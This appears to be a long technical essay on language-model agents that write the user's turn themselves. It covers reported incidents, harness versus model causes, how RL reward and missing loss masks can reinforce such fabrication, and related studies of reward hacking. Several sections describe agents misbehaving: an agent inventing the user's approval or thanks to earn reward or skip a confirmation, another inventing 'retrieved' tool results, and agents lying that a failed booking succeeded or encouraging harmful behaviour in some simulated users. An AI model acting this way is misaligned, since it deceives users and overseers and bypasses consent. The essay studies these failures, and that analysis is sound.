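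One test suggests that the model was continuing the user's text. The user's message ended with the word "post", in a block of settings like those at the top of a blog file. Some replies began with "_id", turning "post" into "post_id". A fault that only exposed hidden formatting could not have produced a continuation that depended on the user's exact characters.

An unfinished message alone did not cause this. When the blogger cut off an ordinary sentence in the middle of a word, the model pointed this out in all 12 trials. The behavior depended on whether the input looked like a document and whether the model had been told that it was in a conversation. Without a system prompt, the model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials, depending on the settings. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it still did so in 9 of 12 trials in one configuration. A prompt saying that the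 model was chatting with a user through a messaging interface reduced this to 0 of 24.

A model that continues a user's document speaks for the user, in the sense that matters for training, only if something treats the continuation as the user's. In two of the blogger's runs, the model did this itself. In one, it wrote a message from an imaginary user about making mooncakes for a grandmother and broke off mid-sentence. It then produced the tag that normally opens its private reasoning, wrote that the user's message had been cut off, and gave advice on mooncake dough. All of this happened in a single response, before any harness could have relabelled the text. Stray markers of this kind appeared in about 1% of the responses, but that figure applies only to inputs chosen to provoke strange behaviour.

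Users on LessWrong got the model to invent much longer text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text* includes a 28-turn conversation in which the model wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns. According to the post, when the user asked afterwards why the model had written such text, it consistently replied that the text had come from the user's prompt. The effect did not reproduce reliably. One commenter saw it about 70% of the time, while another failed in more than 30 attempts on Claude's website and succeeded only through the API.

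The essay *What Claude Saw Below*, whose author generated several hundred of these responses, gives good reasons to doubt some users' suspicion that the model was leaking other people's messages. The supposed user messages were full of phrases that Claude often uses, and many contained details about the author that Claude had stored from earlier chats. Fine-tuning also exposes a model to many user messages as context, so it can imitate them without copying any particular one.

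### The harness, the model or a long conversation

Dwyer first attributed the Claude Code incidents to a fault in the harness. If the harness labeled the model's internal messages as the user's, they would appear to the model as things the user had said. That would explain why it so confidently told Dwyer "that was your message!" The explanation is plausible because such systems also apply the user label to content that no person typed. Anthropic's API, for example, returns tool results to the model inside user messages.

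However, the agent's confidence is weak evidence for this, because Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a model might read user-like text as the user's even when it is correctly labeled. Dwyer later updated the second article to note that people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. The experiments with Opus 5 used direct calls to the model through two separate services, which shows that a model can write as the user without a faulty coding harness.

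Cursor's case is the only one of these in which a company confirmed the causes. The editor sometimes treated a complete response as interrupted and added a message telling the agent to continue. Separately, the model repeated the tags that Cursor uses to mark user messages. Because the software did not neutralise those tags, the model's text could look like a real user message. Cursor's staff said the combination created the costly loop. They later reported that the false continuation messages were much less common in newer versions, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages.

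This suggests that the model and the harness often both contribute. The model can generate the words and the harness can give them a false status, as in Gurram's experiments on invented tool results. A log of what the model sampled, kept separately from the conversation, would settle most individual cases, which screenshots of a finished conversation cannot do. The model wrote the words "Human: I choose B" if they are among the sampled tokens, and the software added them if they appear only in the assembled record.

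Long conversations may also contribute to the problem. Dwyer's update mentions the problem appearing as a conversation nears the limit of the *context window*, the most text a model can process at once. Some older evidence suggests that roles weaken over time. Das and colleagues examined 2023 conversations between pairs of simulated agents and found that the agents rarely swapped roles in the first six messages. Conversations with a swap averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 for the whole dataset. But longer conversations offer more opportunities for a swap, and a swap may itself prolong a conversation, so these averages do not show that length causes swaps. The swap rate also varied up to tenfold with the occupation an agent was playing, and differences in conversation length did not explain this. Role swapping is also a different fault from fabricating a turn, so these counts are at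 most a historical parallel.

Ye and colleagues give a more direct reason to suspect that length matters. They found that the internal signal marking text as system instructions faded steadily the later the text appeared, and that adding real system labels did not restore it. If the signal that separates the agent's text from the user's fades in a similar way, the agent would be more likely to write the user's turn late in a conversation. They did not report testing this for the user's role. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 wrote as the user after an input of a few characters.

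The explanation that fits the most cases is that the models retain a base model's ability to continue any side of a conversation, and that the habit of stopping sometimes fails. This does not explain why the habit fails in a particular model. One Gemini user guessed that Google had trained the model on too many long conversations about retrieving information from documents. One LessWrong commenter guessed that Anthropic had trained Claude to predict users as well as answer them, and another guessed that the model had garbled the markers between turns. None of these reports cites a developer's account of a cause in training, and *What Claude Saw Below* notes that Anthropic had not commented publicly on the Opus 5 behaviour when the essay appeared in August 2026.

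Another commenter on LessWrong suggested that an agent that is inclined to skip a failing test, but has also learned to obey the user, could resolve the conflict by inventing a user who gives permission. Nothing in the incidents shows that this happened, but if it did, reward would be part of the cause.

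## How reward can strengthen a fabricated turn

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever first produced it. If a policy occasionally writes the user's reply and those rollouts score well, training will make it do so more often. The standard derivation of the training update shows why training does not reinforce the simulator's own words in this way, and which assumption fails when the policy writes the user's reply.

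### The gradient of a dialogue

Training adjusts the policy's weights, θ, to increase its average reward. The derivation starts with the probability of one whole rollout, τ. A task supplies the hidden context *c* and the user's opening message *x*₀. In turn *t*, the policy π writes a message *a* from the conversation so far, *H*, and the simulator *u* writes the reply *x*. With *T* agent turns, the probability of the rollout is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

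$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(c, x_0)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} u(x_t \mid H_t, a_t, c)$$

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, divide an agent's history into policy terms and environment terms in the same way. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p(c, x_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log u(x_t \mid H_t, a_t, c)$$

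The average reward, *J*, weights the reward *R* of each possible rollout by its probability. Its derivative follows from the identity ∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p*, the "log-derivative trick", which Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, also use to train a model's private reasoning:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

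The task and the simulator do not depend on θ, so the derivatives of their terms are zero. Only the agent's turns remain:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)\Big]$$

The simulator's replies still influence training because they shape the rest of the conversation and the reward, but the update does not directly make the policy more likely to write them. In practice, the training software replaces *R* with the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline such as the group's average reward. Subtracting the baseline makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

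The reply terms vanish only because the simulator does not depend on θ. Phan and colleagues satisfy this condition by freezing a separate simulator. If the policy writes the reply to turn *k* itself, the simulator's term for that turn is replaced by a policy term, and the gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{x}_k \mid H_k, a_k)\Big)\Big]$$

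where x̂ is the invented reply. The new term raises the probability of the invented words when the rollout scores well. The algorithm is working correctly here, since the policy did generate those tokens. The error lies in the reward, which a scorer may have given because it thought a user had written them.

Some developers deliberately let the simulator depend on θ. *SimRec* (2026), a method for training recommendation agents, supports either a fixed external simulator or self-play, in which the policy's own weights play the user under a different prompt. In self-play, the reply terms do not vanish. The developer can leave them out of the update, which treats the user's side as fixed for that step, or include them, which gives the simulated user the same incentive as the agent and could teach it to be easily pleased. A fabricated turn creates this same incentive unintentionally.

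### A false success in a group of four

Suppose an agent attempts the York booking four times, and a judge that reads only the transcript scores each attempt 1 or 0. In attempts A, B and C, the agent asks for the date and waits for the simulator to reply. In attempt D, it books 15 March without asking, opens a user turn and writes "That's perfect, thanks".

| Rollout | What happens | Reward | Advantage |
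|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks, waits and books the right train | 1 | +1 |
| B | Asks, waits and books the wrong train | 0 | −1 |
| C | Asks, waits and fails to book | 0 | −1 |
| D | Books the wrong day and writes the user's thanks | 1 | +1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so a reward of 1 gives an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a reward of 0 gives −1. The update therefore reinforces A and D equally, although A helped the user and D did not.

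In basic GRPO, all of D's tokens receive this +1. The policy becomes more likely to book without asking, to open a user turn after a booking and to fill that turn with praise. It also becomes less likely to end its turn after a booking, because next-token probabilities add up to 1 and raising the user marker's probability lowers that of the end-of-turn token.

Advantages within a group add up to zero, so D's +1 leaves a total of −1 for the three honest attempts, which asked and waited. B and C failed for other reasons, but the update penalises everything they wrote, including their questions and end-of-turn tokens. On balance, this group trains the policy to stop waiting for the user.

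How strongly the update reinforces a fabricated success depends on how the rest of the group did. If *k* of *G* attempts score 1 and the others score 0, each success has an advantage of

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

In a group of eight, the size Phan and colleagues use, a fabricated success gets an advantage of +2.65 if all seven honest attempts fail, +1 if three succeed, and 0 if all seven succeed. The incentive to fabricate is therefore strongest on tasks the policy can't yet do honestly, which are common early in training.

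Reward can reinforce only what the policy samples. If the policy never writes the user's turn, the update has no fabricated turns to reinforce, even if the judge would fail to penalize them. But even a few fabricated turns per batch would begin to shift the policy toward producing more of them if they scored well.

### When inventing the user's words pays

D was rewarded for invented satisfaction, which can happen only if the scorer treats the user's thanks as evidence of success. Scorers that read dialogue can be easy to fool. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the next human line in everyday conversations, and the untrained version of the same model scored how well each line matched the real one. When the model could reason privately before writing, its score rose to about 1.8 out of 2. But the average log-probability it gave to the real lines fell from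 −3.56 to −10.2, and its lines never won against the real ones in a test with human annotators.

The model had learned to get higher rewards from the judge by writing long replies, repeating details and giving several alternative answers in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that the researchers did not use in training. The trained model was supposed to write human lines, so none of those lines was a fabricated turn. The result is relevant because a policy that can write the user's reactions has one more way to influence such a judge.

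Adding a simulated user does not fix a weak reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) compared training on single replies with training on whole conversations against a simulated user. In both settings, the policy exploited the reward model in some of the same ways, such as by asking several questions at once.

Inventing a satisfied user doesn't raise the reward when the reward depends on what the agent did. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) generates customer-service tasks that each come with a database and a target state. An attempt succeeds only if no rows differ between the final database and the target, ignoring details such as timestamps. Writing "That's perfect, thanks" changes no rows, so D would fail. *SimRec*'s environment similarly checks the recommended item against a list of acceptable ones, regardless of what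 the simulated user says about it.

A database check still leaves some incentive to fabricate the user's turns. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, a corporate travel agent must summarise each change and get an explicit "yes" from the user before making it. The final database doesn't record who said yes. An agent that wrote the "yes" itself and then made the right booking would match the target and receive full reward, despite breaking the rule that protects the user.

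#### Answers that save a turn

An agent can also invent an answer to avoid waiting for one. This pays if delay is costly and the guess is usually right. Under Phan and colleagues' discount for delay, a question that leads to a successful booking one turn later receives a credit of 0.8. An agent that asks, answers itself and books in a single turn receives the full 1 if its guess is right. If *q* is the chance that the guess is right and *s* is the chance of success after a real reply, inventing the answer pays when

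$$q > 0.8\,s$$

If the agent succeeds 90% of the time after a real reply, the guess has to be right more than 72% of the time. Picking one of 30 equally likely dates is right about 3% of the time, so inventing the date would lower the agent's reward. But if users approve 95% of the bookings an agent proposes, inventing their approval would raise it. Even an accurate scorer could therefore teach an agent to skip confirmations but still ask about dates. Without the discount, the guess would have to be right more often than the agent succeeds after a real reply, although a tight limit on turns could still make guessing more rewarding.

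#### Invented tool results

The clearest report of reward leading a model to invent text involves a tool's output. *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions by querying a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as which city is the capital of which state. When the researchers replaced their GRPO-style algorithm with PPO, the agent invented "retrieved" content in the expected format to earn reward. Accuracy fell from 82.75% to 59.62% on one set of questions and from 65.31% to 35.66% on another.

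The reward included points for correct formatting, for queries that returned meaningful results, and for retrieved information that contained a correct answer. If the scoring software accepted text that merely looked like a retrieval, an invented result could earn some of these points. The paper attributes its own algorithm's better performance to more stable training from relative advantages. This does not mean that comparing attempts within a group prevents fabrication in general. In the four-rollout example, D gets its positive advantage from this comparison because the judge accepted D's result.

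Gurram's measurements show how much a scorer can overvalue such answers. On the same 306 attempts, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a simple text comparison and 5.6% under a check of the tools it had called, the resulting data and the values in its answer. The model called no tool in 94% of the attempts. Its answers often passed the text comparison because they mentioned the right city or event title. Gurram tested only finished models, so the gap does not show that reward caused this behaviour, but using the text comparison as a reward would have reinforced it.

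An agent can earn the same reward without fabricating a turn. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe "tool-call hacking", in which research agents call real search tools and then ignore what they return. This earns reward when the reward covers only the format of the calls and the correctness of the final answer, because a model that already knows the answer does not need the search results. One way to detect the problem is to change the returned text and see whether the agent's reasoning changes. That test would not detect an invented result, because there is no returned text to change.

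#### Ending the conversation early

A policy may also gain by ending a conversation while it is going well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly to attract heart reactions, which users often leave as they say goodbye. Heart reactions rose by up to 28% in live tests, but optimising too hard for them led the model to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The model wrote these goodbyes in its own turn, but the same incentive would apply to a policy that could write the user's goodbye.

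In Zeng and colleagues' setup, the simulator ends a conversation by emitting a stop signal. If a harness accepted that signal anywhere in the transcript, the agent could emit it and end the conversation itself. This could increase the agent's reward if the reward is an average over turns, since the agent would avoid difficult turns that might lower the average. It would not increase the reward if an unfinished task scores zero, or if the harness accepts the signal only from the simulator's process.

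### Treating an invention as evidence

A fabricated turn can mislead the policy as well as the scorer, because what the policy writes next depends on the conversation so far. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term *self-delusion* for a model taking its own output as evidence about the world.

"Shaking the Foundations" gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which do not show what the expert knew. It learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the opened box always contained the prize in its data.

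Let *g* be the box that contains the prize and *a* the box that is opened. After seeing the expert open a box, the model should update its belief by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g')\,P(g')} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g = a \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model's own choice carries no such information, because the model did not know *g* when it chose. Ortega and colleagues mark a choice of this kind with the *do-operator*, used in the study of causation for an action imposed from outside the usual process:

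$$P(g \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(g) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The mistake is using the first formula where the second applies. In the booking dialogue, *g* is the date the user wants. A user who writes "15 March" almost certainly wants to travel on 15 March. If the policy writes "15 March" without knowing the goal, and all 30 dates are equally likely, the probability that the user wants that date is still 1 in 30. A policy that does not track who wrote the words will treat the date as settled, which removes the reason to ask again. Ye and colleagues found that models identify speakers partly by how the text sounds, so an invented reply that sounds like a user may be especially misleading.

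Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer task, in which an agent repeatedly chose among five options that paid out at different rates. The agent imitated a modelled expert who chose the best option 60% of the time, but it was not told which option was best. In three runs of 20 rounds, an agent that treated its past choices as evidence settled on a wrong option twice, while an agent that learned only from the payouts was mostly choosing the best option by the end of all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but they show how a model can become more confident by repeating itself.

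The effect is small when the conversation already contains enough real information. If the user has said "14 March", an invented "15 March" conflicts with the record. The danger is greatest when the agent has just asked for information it doesn't have and a reply is due.

To prevent self-delusion, Ortega and colleagues propose training models to treat their own tokens as interventions and the user's tokens as observations. They note that either party may produce any given word, so the model has to learn to treat it both ways. A fabricated turn makes this harder because the policy wrote it but it carries the user's label. The method would have to classify tokens by who generated them, since relying on the label would lead the model to treat its own invention as evidence.

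#### Whether further training corrects the mistake

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions, with feedback from the environment, eliminates these delusions in the limit. In experiments with small models on simple games, they also found fewer delusions after retraining. For example, a model that guesses which box to open and often finds a frog will learn that its choice of box is not evidence of where the prize is.

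The proof assumes that the environment supplies the consequences. In a fabricated turn, the policy supplies part of them, and the result then depends on whether the reward still reflects what really happened. Douglas and colleagues represent each round of retraining as a new policy that chooses actions with the probabilities they had in successful attempts. For a policy that either fabricates a reply or waits for one, Bayes' rule gives

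$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{fabricate})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{wait})} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(\text{fabricate})}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{wait})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{fabricate})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{wait})}$$

Suppose the policy fabricates one reply in a thousand and succeeds 25% of the time when it waits for the real reply. If the judge accepts every fabricated success, the odds of fabricating quadruple in each round, and after five rounds the policy fabricates about half the time. If a database check accepts only the 1 in 30 guesses that are right, the odds fall by a factor of 7.5 per round. This idealised calculation assumes fixed success rates, and GRPO changes a policy more gradually. But it shows how the same kind of training can remove the failure in one system and entrench it in another.

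### Exploiting a simulator that really replies

An agent can also earn undeserved reward by influencing a simulator that writes its own replies. The derivation above still holds in this case, because every reply comes from a process that doesn't depend on θ, so the problem is in the simulator's behaviour.

Zeng and colleagues tested this by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user. They ran the training twice, with the simulator's temperature set to 0.1 for predictable replies and 1.0 for more varied ones. The agent trained with the predictable simulator earned higher rewards and improved faster. They then tested both agents on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 playing the user.

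The agent from the low-temperature run kept its high scores with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent from the high-temperature run held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent. The researchers conclude that the low-temperature agent had learned to exploit the predictable simulator, for example by using phrases that drew out extra hints.

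The drop with an unfamiliar simulator is good evidence that the agent had become too specialised. It is weaker evidence that the agent had learned to extract hints from the simulator, since it could also have become used to one simulator's style. More varied replies helped in either case, but they would not necessarily help against fabricated turns, because an agent that writes the user's reply does not depend on the simulator's reply. For the same reason, changing the simulator could reveal this kind of exploitation and miss fabrication.

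*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that learned to mislead simulated users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same model also played the users who gave the ratings, except in one setting that used GPT-4o-mini. In a ticket-booking setting, the agent tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the agent admitted the error. The agent learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

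The agent told these lies in its own turn, and the simulated user really gave the good ratings. A fabricated "That's perfect, thanks" would produce a similar transcript without the agent having to persuade anyone. Comparing the claim about the booking with the tool's error message exposes the lie, but exposing the fabricated turn requires a record of who generated the thanks.

In the same study's simulated therapy conversations, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of the population. It behaved appropriately with most other users. Adding safety training had limited effect, and filtering the training data with another language model sometimes led to subtler manipulation. If fabrication is similarly selective, a policy might write the user's words only in the few situations where doing so earns reward, and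 an average over all conversations would make the problem look negligible. This is an inference from a different fault, but it is a reason to measure fabrication separately for each type of task.

### Measurements during training

No study on arXiv appears to have measured how often a dialogue agent fabricates user turns as its training progresses. The knowledge-graph experiment comes closest. Its researchers observed invented tool results, rather than user turns, during reinforcement learning and linked them to reward, but the paper gives examples instead of a rate.

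*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tracked a related fault during training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and use tools, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. As the reward rose, the model more often hallucinated tool use when it had no tool or only irrelevant ones. This shows that training for a useful skill can make a model apply it where it should not. But the rise in both measures does not establish that one caused the other, and the study does not show that the model began to write the tools' replies.

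The same design would work for fabricated user turns. Researchers could have each saved copy talk to the same simulator and count the user turns in the policy's own output. They could then train one agent with a judge that reads the transcript and another with a database check, to test this analysis's main prediction that fabrication grows when the scorer treats fabricated turns as real and declines when it does not.

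## Leaving the simulator's words out of the training update

The simulator's words should not contribute to the training update, because the simulator does not depend on the policy's weights. But the training software receives the conversation as one stream of tokens and can compute the policy's probability for any of them, including the simulator's. Developers use a loss mask to mark the tokens the software should leave out.

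### The masked objective

The mask is 1 for every token the policy generated and 0 for everything else. With *m* for the mask, *A* for the advantage and *G* for the number of rollouts in a group, the GRPO objective becomes

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{\sum_j m_{i,j}} \sum_j m_{i,j}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,j}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,j},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, d_{i,j}\Big]$$

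Here ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. The clip function limits how much the objective can gain from moving that ratio away from 1. The last term, *d*, measures how far the policy has drifted from a *reference model* at that token, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before the training run. *Search-R1* trains its search agents with this form of objective, and Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *ICPRL*, use a closely related one for agents that solve physics puzzles from images.

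In the booking dialogue, the mask looks like this:

| Tokens | Content | Generated by | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | user marker, "I need a train to York.", end-of-turn token, agent marker | simulator and harness | 0 |
| 11–19 | "What date do you want to travel?" and end-of-turn token | policy | 1 |
| 20–25 | user marker, "14 March.", end-of-turn token, agent marker | simulator and harness | 0 |
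| 26–31 | "Booked for 14 March." and end-of-turn token | policy | 1 |

The mask adds up to 15, the number of tokens the policy generated. With an advantage of +1.73, each of those tokens gets a weight of 1.73 / 15, or about 0.12. Tokens 19 and 31 are included because they are end-of-turn tokens that the policy generated.

A mask of 0 removes a token from the loss but leaves it in the model's context. The probability of token 28, the agent's "14", depends on token 21, the user's "14". If the developer hid the user's reply completely, training would reward the agent for naming a date it had no way of knowing. *RETOOLSQL* (Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to write database queries with tools, also stresses that later turns have to use the evidence that earlier tool calls returned. The update doesn't train the model to predict the user's "14 March", but it can still change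 how the model reads those words, for example by making it copy dates more reliably.

### The ratio, the penalty and the token count

The mask has to cover every part of the objective that depends on individual tokens. In the formula above, each token has its own ratio, so a mask of 0 removes the ratio along with everything else. Some algorithms use one ratio for a whole rollout instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, the guide subtitled *What Broke & Why*, gives GSPO as an example. That ratio is an average over tokens, and the average has to skip the masked ones:

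$$s_i = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_j m_{i,j}\,\log \rho_{i,j}}{\sum_j m_{i,j}}\right)$$

Suppose training has made each of the policy's 15 tokens 25% more likely and has not changed its predictions for the six tokens between its two turns. With the mask, *s* is 1.25, and a clipping limit of 20% removes any incentive to raise the policy's token probabilities further. Without the mask, the average covers all 21 tokens and *s* is only 1.17, so the update keeps raising them after the point where the developer wanted it to stop.

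*Search-R1* also applies the mask to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Without the mask, the penalty would also compare the two models' predictions of what the user or search engine will write next. This might do little harm, and could even slow a drift towards writing the user's turns. But the penalty would then limit the agent's predictions of others' text as well as its own behaviour, and a long reply from the user could account for most of it.

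The token count in the denominator is easier to overlook, because masked tokens add nothing to the sum even if the software counts them. If the software divides by 21 instead of 15, the booking dialogue's contribution shrinks to 71% of its proper size. The contribution shrinks much more when tools return long texts. *Search-R1* allows up to 500 tokens of retrieved content, so if an agent wrote 100 tokens and received 500, the contribution would shrink to a sixth.

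Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, measured the same kind of dilution for whole rollouts. About 40% of the rollouts in their training batches had an advantage of zero, so they added nothing to the update but still counted in the average. When they cut this share to about 28%, the size of the gradient rose by a factor of 1.16, close to the 1.2 expected from the larger share of rollouts that contributed (0.72 / 0.60).

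Uneven shrinkage is a more serious problem than uniform shrinkage because it changes what the agent learns, while common optimisers largely compensate for uniform shrinkage. Suppose an agent writes 15 tokens in each of two equally good conversations, one with 6 tokens of inserted text and the other with 60. Averaging over every token in each conversation would give the terse user's conversation 3.6 times the weight of the talkative user's.

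Developers also have to choose which tokens to average together. *Search-R1* averages over all the policy's tokens in the rollout, so each has a weight of 1/15 in the booking dialogue. Xu and colleagues average within each turn, so each token in the question has a weight of 1/9 and each token in the confirmation has a weight of 1/6. Averaging by turn gives more weight to tokens in short turns, including the end-of-turn token after a brief question.

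Masking does not fix a further problem with PPO's *critic*, the extra network that estimates the expected reward. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that the conversation usually grows by one token between the policy's choices, but by a whole block when the other side replies. In the booking dialogue, the policy chooses token 19 after reading 18 tokens, and makes its next choice after reading 25. According to *Turn-PPO*, these jumps make the critic's estimates noisier, so the paper estimates advantages for turns instead of tokens. GRPO avoids this problem because it has no critic.

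### What the policy learns without a mask

If the developer leaves out the mask, the update gains an extra term for the simulator's replies *x*:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[A \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid H_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Success therefore makes the policy more likely to write the user's words itself, and failure makes it less likely, even though the policy did not generate those words.

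The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all four attempts at the York booking ask the same question and get the answer "14 March", the updates to the probability of that answer roughly cancel. The remaining effect comes from the covariance between the advantage and the user's words. The policy becomes more likely to produce user replies that tend to accompany success, such as "That's perfect, thanks", and less likely to produce those that tend to accompany failure, such as "No, I said the 14th".

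An unmasked update therefore trains the policy to write a satisfied user's replies. If the policy runs past the end of its own turn, it is most likely to produce these replies, and a judge that reads the transcript may reward them. This follows from the formula, but the published ablations of masking don't test it. They report reward and accuracy, not how often the policy writes the other party's text.

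The user's words can also have a disproportionate effect on the update. Increasing a token's log-probability changes the model's raw score for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. If the policy gives one of its own tokens a probability of 0.95, the factor is 0.05. If it gives all 30 dates equal probability, the factor for the user's "14" is 0.97, about 19 times as large. A policy mostly samples tokens to which it gives high probability, but the user's words can be improbable under the policy. A few such words can therefore outweigh many of the agent's own, which may be one reason why training without a mask is unstable.

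A policy trained with tools may learn the contents of the tools' output. Kakkar and colleagues warn that an unmasked update would reward their model for memorising rows from the training databases. They want the model to learn when and how to look things up, because it will later have to work with other databases.

### Experiments with and without masking

Several research groups have trained the same model with and without a mask. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, where an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference.

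| Training method | Model | Source of the search results | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Search-R1* | Qwen2.5-7B | search over Wikipedia | 43.1% | 34.3% |
| *Search-R1* | Qwen2.5-3B | search over Wikipedia | 30.3% | 26.2% |
| *ZeroSearch* | LLaMA-3.2-3B | a second language model | 36.1% | 34.5% |

Masking raised the average score in all three comparisons, but the 7-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model trained without it still beat the 30.4% scored by a baseline that retrieved passages without reinforcement learning. The 3-billion-parameter model trained without masking scored slightly below its equivalent baseline of 27.0%. *Search-R1* describes the benefit of masking as consistent, although the smaller model did slightly better without it on two of the seven datasets.

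*ZeroSearch* (2025) is the closest of these experiments to training with a simulated user, because a language model writes the masked text. Removing the mask changed accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points and made no difference on two of the seven datasets. But the reward during training fell substantially without the mask, which the paper attributes to unstable training.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) report the most dramatic result in *Tool-Star*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to combine a search engine, a web browser and a code interpreter. When they did not mask the tools' output, the reward rapidly collapsed to −1. Their scoring scheme gives 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for output in the wrong format, so the model had stopped producing usable output.

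Dong and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of training with a single tool, where they write that *masking* did not lead to such "hacking". The contrast only makes sense if they mean training without a mask. They suggest that feedback from several tools makes training less stable. That would fit the milder losses in *Search-R1*, which uses one tool, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. *Search-R1* ran its ablation with PPO and a small penalty for drifting from the reference model. Dong and colleagues used GRPO and set the penalty to zero, so nothing in the objective pulled the policy back towards its starting point.

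Nobody appears to have published the same ablation for a simulated user's replies. These are usually much shorter than search results, so they would make up less of an unmasked update. But a user's thanks or complaint is better evidence of whether the conversation succeeded than a Wikipedia page is, so the replies could covary more strongly with the advantage. It is not clear which effect would be larger.

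### Faults in building the mask

A developer who intends to train only on the policy's tokens can still train on the wrong ones. The policy generates tokens, but the harness usually works with messages. It parses the policy's output, carries out any tool calls, adds the results and uses a template to turn the conversation back into tokens. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for training agents, notes that these steps can change how the text divides into tokens, remove earlier reasoning or rewrite a tool call in a different format. If the training software has only the final text, it has to infer which parts the policy wrote, and it may be wrong.

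#### Masks rebuilt from text

One way to guess which text the agent didn't write is to look for labels. *R1-Searcher* (2025) puts special tokens around retrieved documents and masks everything between them in the loss. *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) trains small models to imitate larger ones. It uses parsing rules to divide each transcript into reasoning, actions and observations, and leaves the observations out of the loss.

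These methods work if the harness alone writes the labels and the labels cover everything it adds. If a retrieved page contained the closing tag, the rest of the page could count as the policy's words. If the policy wrote an opening tag and invented a document, the mask would exclude text that the policy wrote from the update.

The harness may also add text that looks like the agent's. When an agent in *Search-R1* produces neither a search nor an answer, the harness adds "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." to the agent's output. The policy did not generate this sentence, but no document tags surround it, so a mask based only on those tags would train the agent to produce it. *Search-R1* defines its mask only in terms of generated and retrieved tokens, so it is unclear whether the mask covers this sentence.

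#### Changed token boundaries

The same text can correspond to several token sequences. A policy might generate "travel" as "tra" and "vel", while the tokenizer encodes the finished word as a single token. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes how this happens in multi-turn training, where the harness sends the conversation back as text and tokenizing it again may produce different tokens from those the policy sampled.

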